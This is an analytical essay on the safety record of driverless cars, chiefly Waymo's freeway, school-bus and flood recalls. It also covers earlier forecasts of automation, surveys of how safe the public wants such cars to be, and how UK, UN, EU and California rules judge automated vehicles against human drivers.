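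On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and rides. The department said the US 101 incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", in a statement quoted in WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The ban has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

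Waymo replied that the US 101 encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets, while continuing to test there with specialists at the wheel. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 cars. At the end of the month it was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off freeways.

Waymo says that none of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision, but eleven is a small number. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24 per cent chance of ending in a collision, the chance of eleven entries without one would be

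0.76<sup>11</sup> = 0.05, or 5 per cent

So the clean record cannot rule out a risk of nearly one in four per entry. The true risk is probably much lower, because the cars can still brake for people and machinery, but showing that requires other evidence.

It is also hard to tell whether the summer update helped, because Waymo has not published its freeway mileage. The filings describe 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. Those counts are similar, but Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin by the autumn, so its cars may have driven more freeway miles in the second period. If they drove three times as far, the rate per mile fell by more than 70 per cent. That would be a real improvement in the software, but the danger to a road worker depends on how often cars come through the cones, regardless of how far the fleet drives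 elsewhere.

Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on just two days. The cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next may too. The 13 entries are therefore not independent mistakes, which weakens the calculation above. This clustering also makes the failure more dangerous than the same number of scattered human errors, because a crew could face several cars in one night.

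### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car coming from a side street stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side, passing near the students getting off. NHTSA described the incident and opened an investigation in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

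In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software already had features to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car moved off. The car had perceived the bus and begun to obey the rule about stopping, but the rule against obstructing buses overrode it.

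The fault first appeared in the August release, so the long record of earlier versions did not reveal it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from Waymo's accumulated miles. This case supports his point, although the crash rate may have barely changed. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault.

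Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 cars in December. Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By then Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

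On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo drove on, followed by a fifth car.

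This failure differed from the one in the recall because the software had stopped the car and requested the right information, but a person gave the wrong answer. An investigator who looked only at the video would have blamed the software for that person's mistake, although the software still needed help with something most drivers can see for themselves.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. That is strong evidence that the update did not end the problem, but it doesn't show that the update failed to reduce it. If there were 10 incidents in the two months before the update and 15 in the ten months after it, most would have happened after the update even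 though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 1.5. The actual total is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. Later changes may well have worked where the first did not. However, schools close for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches the violation.

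### Floods, a power cut and an officer's signal

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that its cars may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The car's perception had worked at least well enough to justify stopping, but the car proceeded cautiously when it should have stayed out of the water.

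Waymo responded on the same day by excluding more roads and weather conditions where floods were likely, and it filed a recall of 3,791 cars in May. These restrictions narrowed the operational design domain without improving the cars' ability to judge water. That is a reasonable stopgap if Waymo can predict where water will collect, but apparently it could not always do so. CBS News reports that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after cars entered flooded streets. An NHTSA letter about the recall lists the final remedy as still under development.

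In December 2025, a fire cut the power in part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights. They blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator Head Topics. Waymo shut down the service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

California drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a stop sign. Waymo's cars seem to have been too cautious about acting on that rule, but the account has too little detail to identify the cause. Only another large power cut would show whether Waymo has fixed the problem. A power cut also stalls many of the cars at once, whereas human drivers are slow and confused at a dark junction but don't usually need to be towed in dozens.

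A recall filed on 19 November 2026 concerns police hand signals. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped on 8 May when the officer told it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

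The car detected the signal, interpreted it correctly and followed it, but stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of sight. This does not quite fit any of the three kinds of fault. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, too recently for anyone to know whether the correction will last.

### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety operator was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

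In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet (a distance also reported in The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*). The car was trying to pull over, which is usually the right thing to do after a crash, but its software had not registered that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

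### What case reports leave out

Publicity affects which cases investigators hear about. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a single media report, and video of the Interstate 280 incident drew more than 3.3 million views. A human driver who edged around a patrol car would rarely attract that much attention. But relying on publicity can also make a problem look smaller than it is. When NHTSA opened the investigation, it noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

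Case reports also leave out the successes, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them alone. The 19 violations in Austin would mean a failure rate of 1 per cent if Waymo's cars had met 1,900 stopped buses, and 0.1 per cent if they had met 19,000. The number of freeway closures that the cars avoided is also uncertain.

Even if Waymo's failure rate were known, it would need to be compared with the rate for human drivers. Before the December recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed information about how often human drivers improperly pass school buses, but the filing gives no figures. The NTSB's map of 12 January shows five other vehicles that passed the same bus as a Waymo, four of them before the Waymo did. This isn't enough to estimate a human rate, because it covers only one bus, which investigators studied because a Waymo had passed it, and the account doesn't give the number of drivers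 who stopped and waited.

School districts may be able to collect better data. The bus in Austin had cameras that record any vehicle passing its stop arms, with or without a human driver. If a district combined such recordings with counts of the Waymo and human-driven cars that met its buses, it could directly compare how often each kind passed a stop arm.

There is even less evidence about how people handle closed roads. In April 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled into an area blocked by cones near a freeway ramp, and both human drivers and other Waymo cars followed it in. Six Waymos got stuck, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The episode shows that people do drive into closed roads, at least when following another car, but it doesn't show how often they do so alone.

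Collisions also need to be compared with what a human driver would have done. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Head Topics reports that the car was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, and that the girl had climbed out of a stopped car in a line of traffic. An attentive person might have driven more slowly outside a school at drop-off time, or might have hit her harder. Investigators would have to reconstruct the crash to find out.

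One well-documented entry into a closed lane is enough for regulators to establish that a fault exists, and another after the update is enough to establish that the correction was incomplete. Neither finding requires knowing how often human drivers make the same mistake. California could therefore have good grounds to keep the cars off freeways even though a Los Angeles Times analysis found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Deciding whether the cars handle closures worse than people do would require counting the closures each group encountered and how many they entered.

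## What forecasters, the public and the law expect of automated drivers

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of work computers could not take over. They doubted that anyone could write down rules that reproduce what a driver does when turning left across the path of oncoming cars, because the driver has to take so much into account. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quotes this passage and adds that Google announced several self-driving Toyota Priuses six years later.

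Levy and Murnane were largely right that driving is hard to reduce to written rules. Nobody has written down everything a driver does, so developers instead trained programs on huge numbers of examples. Levy and Murnane had made a similar claim in a 2003 paper with David Autor. The economist Daniel Susskind cites it as a case of economists underestimating technology, because a type of driverless car appeared two years later. That seems harsh, since the best-known driverless cars of 2005 raced on a desert course where they didn't have to turn across oncoming traffic.

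*The New Division of Labor* (Levy and Murnane, 2004) also describes the opposite mistake, in which a committee inferred general competence from one performance. In 1964 the committee, which included the chemist Linus Pauling, warned President Johnson that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. Computers could already play chess well, so it was easy to assume that one would soon cross a crowded room and pick an apple from a bowl, as a four-year-old can. That problem was still unsolved forty years later.

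### Promises with dates

Companies made more specific forecasts, which are easier to score.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google: self-driving cars commercially available | 2012 | 2022 | Waymo sold driverless rides in part of the Phoenix area from 2020, but nobody sold a driverless car |
| Chris Urmson, Google: a self-driving car on sale | 2015 | 2019 | None on sale |
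| Elon Musk, Tesla: a drive from Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls | 2016 | 2017 | Did not happen |
| Musk: over a million robotaxis on the road | 2019 | 2020 | None in 2020, and about 800 authorised in Texas by October 2026 |
| Musk: robotaxis for about half the US population | 2025 | 2025 | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in the car |

Brin spoke at the signing of California's law on driverless cars. MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) gives his forecast as a decade, while eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder* quotes him as saying that people could "count on one hand" the years until they could try the cars. Both may be accurate, because people could try the cars before they could buy them. Google's evidence at the time was over 300,000 miles of self-driving without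 an accident. At the human rate of about four police-reported crashes per million miles, ordinary drivers would average 1.2 crashes over that distance and would have a chance of *e*<sup>−1.2</sup>, or about 30 per cent, of having none.

Levin (2015) reports in *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think* that Urmson hoped his 12-year-old son would never need a driving licence. Californians can get one at 16, so Urmson was hoping for self-driving cars within about four years. Levin thought Google was on course to beat the forecasts of car executives, most of whom expected to wait a decade or more, but the executives' forecasts proved more accurate.

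Musk's forecasts depended most on success spreading quickly from place to place. A drive across the country requires one system to cope with every road on the route. To have a million robotaxis within about a year, Tesla would have needed new software to make cars it had already sold driverless, in many cities at once. Urmson's goal depended on something similar, since a car that makes a licence unnecessary has to go wherever its owner does. Brin's forecast of commercial availability could come true with a service in a single suburb, which is roughly what happened.

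Forecasters made the same leap about trucking. In *RoboTruckers*, Karen Levy (2021) cites a 2016 White House forecast that automation would threaten or substantially alter 80 to 100 per cent of heavy-truck driving jobs. In a celebrated test, an automated truck carried 50,000 cans of beer 120 miles through Colorado, with a safety driver and an escort of four patrol cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks. Levy predicted "a slope, not a cliff", partly because truckers, besides driving, inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers.

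She also repeated the common view that automated vehicles drive best on highways, which have fewer pedestrians and more predictable obstacles. That was a reasonable guess about ordinary traffic, but Waymo opened its driverless service on city streets and added freeways years later. Forecasters can misjudge which environment is harder, as well as how long it will take to move from one to the other.

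### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, who warned against mistaking performance for competence, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He also keeps a chart of 20 forecasts by executives, dating from 2017. By his count, none of the 18 due by 2025 had come true.

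Brooks gave a separate date for each stage in the spread of driverless taxis. He expected a restricted service in one major American city no earlier than 2021, and service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028. He expected taxis that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere within an area no earlier than 2032, and gave 2035 for service on every street in Greenwich Village. Brooks thinks people wrongly assume that research, hype and large-scale deployment move at the same speed.

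His clearest miss is his forecast for driverless taxis that stop anywhere. He wrote in January 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he doesn't fully concede, because remote staff help the cars and because the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers do, rarely dropping him at his own house. He says the cars are believed to need remote help every few miles, though companies don't publish the figure.

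The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 gives his objection some force. In a statement that Brooks reproduces, Waymo said its cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came faster than staff could answer, which delayed some cars. A passenger would hardly notice the remote staff on a normal day, but how well the service coped with an unusual day depended partly on how many of them were working.

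Whether Brooks was wrong therefore depends on what "driverless" means. His 2032 date still stands if it means that nobody ever advises the car, but he was eight years too pessimistic if it means what a passenger can buy. The passenger's meaning seems better for a forecast about taxis, and the stricter meaning is better for judging what the software can do alone.

He admits other errors more readily. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30 per cent of American sales no earlier than 2027, and now calls that far too optimistic, since their share was under 8.5 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. He also failed to foresee how often SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would fly, and a laboratory robot that could carry a parcel from van to doorway appeared later than he expected.

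Most of these predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given date, which makes them easy to get right. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a perfect record so far. Brooks chose dates close enough that he could have been wrong, so his record is some evidence of skill, but mainly of skill at spotting promises that wouldn't be met on time.

Some of his newer judgements already look doubtful. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". By November, Tesla was running taxis without an employee in the car in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, though many of the service areas were small. Waymo had 13 operating areas, more than the ten American cities it had promised for the year. It would still need to nearly quadruple that number in 2027 to reach 50 cities before the date he predicted.

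### How safe people want the cars to be

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China. Some judged the risks of self-driving vehicles and others those of human-driven ones. Each scenario gave a frequency of traffic harm, and respondents said whether it was acceptable. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers for each kind of vehicle, then compared the risks that equal shares of people would accept. If half accepted one death per 100 million kilometres from human drivers, for example, but only one per 500 million from self-driving vehicles, the self-driving vehicles would have to be five times as safe to be equally acceptable.

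This method implied that people would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. In Waymo's own figures, the human benchmark for injury crashes is 5.6 times the company's rate, which would meet the lower standard but is far short of a hundred. The insurers' study, which counted crashes that people would report to police, found a ratio of 3.2, too low for either standard. This comparison is rough, because many of those crashes were minor and Waymo's record on deaths is too short to judge.

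*How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars*, by Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021), reports three studies with 4,566 participants on how safe a self-driving car would have to be before people would stop relying on human drivers. Participants set extremely high standards. The researchers attribute these standards to two biases that proved hard to change: people distrust algorithms, and they think they drive better than average.

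The second bias is an old finding. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88 per cent of a group of American students thought they drove more safely than the median driver in the group. They can't all have been right. Such a belief makes a modest improvement look like a bad deal. If a woman thinks her crash rate is half the average, a car that is 20 per cent safer than average has

0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6

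times the risk she expects from driving herself.

She may be correct, though, because a few very dangerous drivers pull up the mean crash rate. If nine of ten drivers have one crash each over a decade and the tenth has eleven, the mean is two, and nine of the ten are safer than average. A sober, attentive driver is sensible to refuse a car that is barely safer than average, whatever biases other people have.

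General opinion polls use simpler questions. Levy cites a 2017 Gartner survey in which 55 per cent of respondents said they would not ride in a fully autonomous car. In February 2025 the American motoring organisation AAA reported that 53 per cent of drivers would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Thirteen per cent said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. The samples and questions differed, but the two surveys give little sign that the public became more willing to ride in automated cars over those eight years.

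People's behavior may matter more than their answers to pollsters. Waymo says it provides over half a million rides a week, according to Sataua. But its passengers choose to ride, so they don't represent everyone else on the road. Surveys of willingness to ride also leave out the views of cyclists, who share the road with the cars without having agreed to it.

### Whether to wait

In a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued that waiting for nearly perfect automated cars would lead to more deaths. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They did this for hundreds of possible futures, varying such things as how fast the cars spread and improved. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all the futures in the short run and in all of them in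 the long run. In some, the difference exceeded half a million lives.

A simpler calculation shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year and automated cars take over a tenth of the driving, which would otherwise account for 4,000 of them. Cars that are 10 per cent safer save 400 lives a year. If society waits ten years for cars that are 90 per cent safer, it gives up

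10 × 400 = 4,000 lives

and gains nothing in return, provided the better cars would have arrived on the same date anyway. Kalra and Groves thought they might arrive sooner under early deployment, because developers learn from having cars on the road.

The argument is much weaker if early deployment delays the better cars. Those cars save 3,600 lives a year in this example, so a delay of about 13 months would cancel the gain. Such delays are realistic. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona stopped the company's tests there, and Levy quotes a safety campaigner who thought the crash had set public confidence back "years if not decades". Cruise never recovered from its 2023 crash. But Waymo kept expanding throughout, so one company's failure need not stop the others.

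A 10 per cent improvement is also nearly impossible to verify in advance. Showing that a fleet's death rate was 10 per cent below the human rate would take about 22 billion miles by RAND's method for calculating test mileages, or over a century at Waymo's recent pace of roughly 200 million miles a year. A regulator following the permissive policy would have to rely on injury crashes, simulations and engineering arguments. A much larger improvement would show up after far fewer miles, so a demanding standard has the practical advantage of being verifiable.

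Bryan Reimer of MIT argues for a higher standard on different grounds, one of which is that people expect robots to be better than humans. He told Sataua in November 2026, a week after California barred Waymo from freeways, that human drivers are a reasonable starting point but that a company wanting to expand has "gotta be magnitudes safer". He gave no calculation, but taken literally, even one order of magnitude means 90 per cent fewer crashes.

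Expansion makes the public's reaction harder to manage. If Waymo drove 20 billion miles a year at its reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would have about 13,400 injury crashes a year, or 37 a day. Human drivers would have about 75,000 over the same distance by Waymo's benchmark, so the cars would prevent a great deal of harm. But each Waymo crash would have a victim and a company to blame, and nobody could name the people who had been spared injury.

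Another objection is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Society punishes those people rather than accepting their driving. This is a good reason to expect more from a machine, which can't get drunk. It is a weaker reason to keep a machine off the road when it would replace a drunk driver. But careful drivers are the better comparison for deciding whether a particular crash was excusable.

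### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly avoided the average driver.

| Rules | Comparison with a person | Limits on conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers | Stated locations and circumstances |
| United Nations, Regulation 157 | Must avoid collisions that a modelled careful driver would avoid | Roads without pedestrians or cyclists, with a barrier between directions |
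| European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 | Makers set a safety target, using crash data and data on careful driving where available | Set areas, set routes and automated parking |
| California, April 2026 | None in the state's announcement | Permits, plus limits on location, speed, weather and fleet size |

The British Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without them. The second aim concerns total harm. The first resembles the existing law on careless driving, which motorists break if they drive below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to what the motorist did on one occasion, so a long record without crashes is not a defence.

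It is less clear whether an automated car must meet the standard every time or only over its whole record, because the Act uses the phrase "level of safety". The answer therefore depends largely on the statement of principles. The government called for evidence on the statement in June 2025 and planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

The United Nations' first regulation on automated driving, adopted in 2020, defines a careful driver in numbers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while a person stays ready to take over, originally at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 130 km/h. Such a system must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When another car cuts in, the regulation judges what is preventable by the standard of a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start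 braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before this driver starts braking.

If the model driver would have stopped in time, the system must too. This works much like Waymo's simulated attentive driver, except that a regulator chose the reaction times. It applies a human standard to each situation with unusual precision, but only to situations that someone has modelled. A driver model defined by reaction times also doesn't cover how to interpret a row of cones.

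The EU's regulation covers vehicles that need no driver. Manufacturers propose their own safety target, and the regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American rate of 1.09. At 60 mph it is 0.17. A fast vehicle must therefore be safer per mile than a slow one to meet the same hourly target, so the target is an odd basis for comparing a city shuttle with a motorway coach. The target is an average, but the regulation also requires the vehicle to handle specific hazards.

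The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require a maker of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to open a commercial service. The maker must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and its operations are safe. The test mileage can expose obvious faults but is far too low to measure a crash rate, so regulators must rely mostly on the safety case.

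Once the cars are in service, police can issue a notice to the company when a car commits a moving violation. This applies traffic law to each act, regardless of how often people commit the same violation. The department can also restrict where, how fast and in what weather a fleet drives.

An automated fleet can meet a standard based on average safety but fail one applied to each driving situation. Suppose that over the same distance human drivers have 100 crashes in ordinary traffic and 2 at roadworks, while the fleet has 15 and 6. The fleet has 79 per cent fewer crashes overall (21 against 102), but three times as many at roadworks. Most road users are safer, but road workers are at greater risk, and they may reasonably object to bearing that risk for everyone else's benefit.

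Applying the situational standard strictly would keep this fleet off the road and result in 81 more crashes. Whether a car passes would also depend on how finely the regulator divides driving into situations. A car exactly as safe as people in each of 100 kinds of situation would fail about five tests by chance if each test had a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. People don't drive carefully and competently in every situation either.

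Restricting the conditions a fleet may drive in is often the best compromise, because the fleet can keep preventing crashes where it drives well. California did this when it banned Waymo from driving on freeways but left its service on surface streets running. That restriction is simple to follow because freeways are on the map. Roadworks, floods and police operations move around, so a car has to recognise them or be warned. California's new rules let local emergency officials send companies an electronic boundary around an incident, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The system doesn't help until an official sends the boundary, and the first car may arrive before then.
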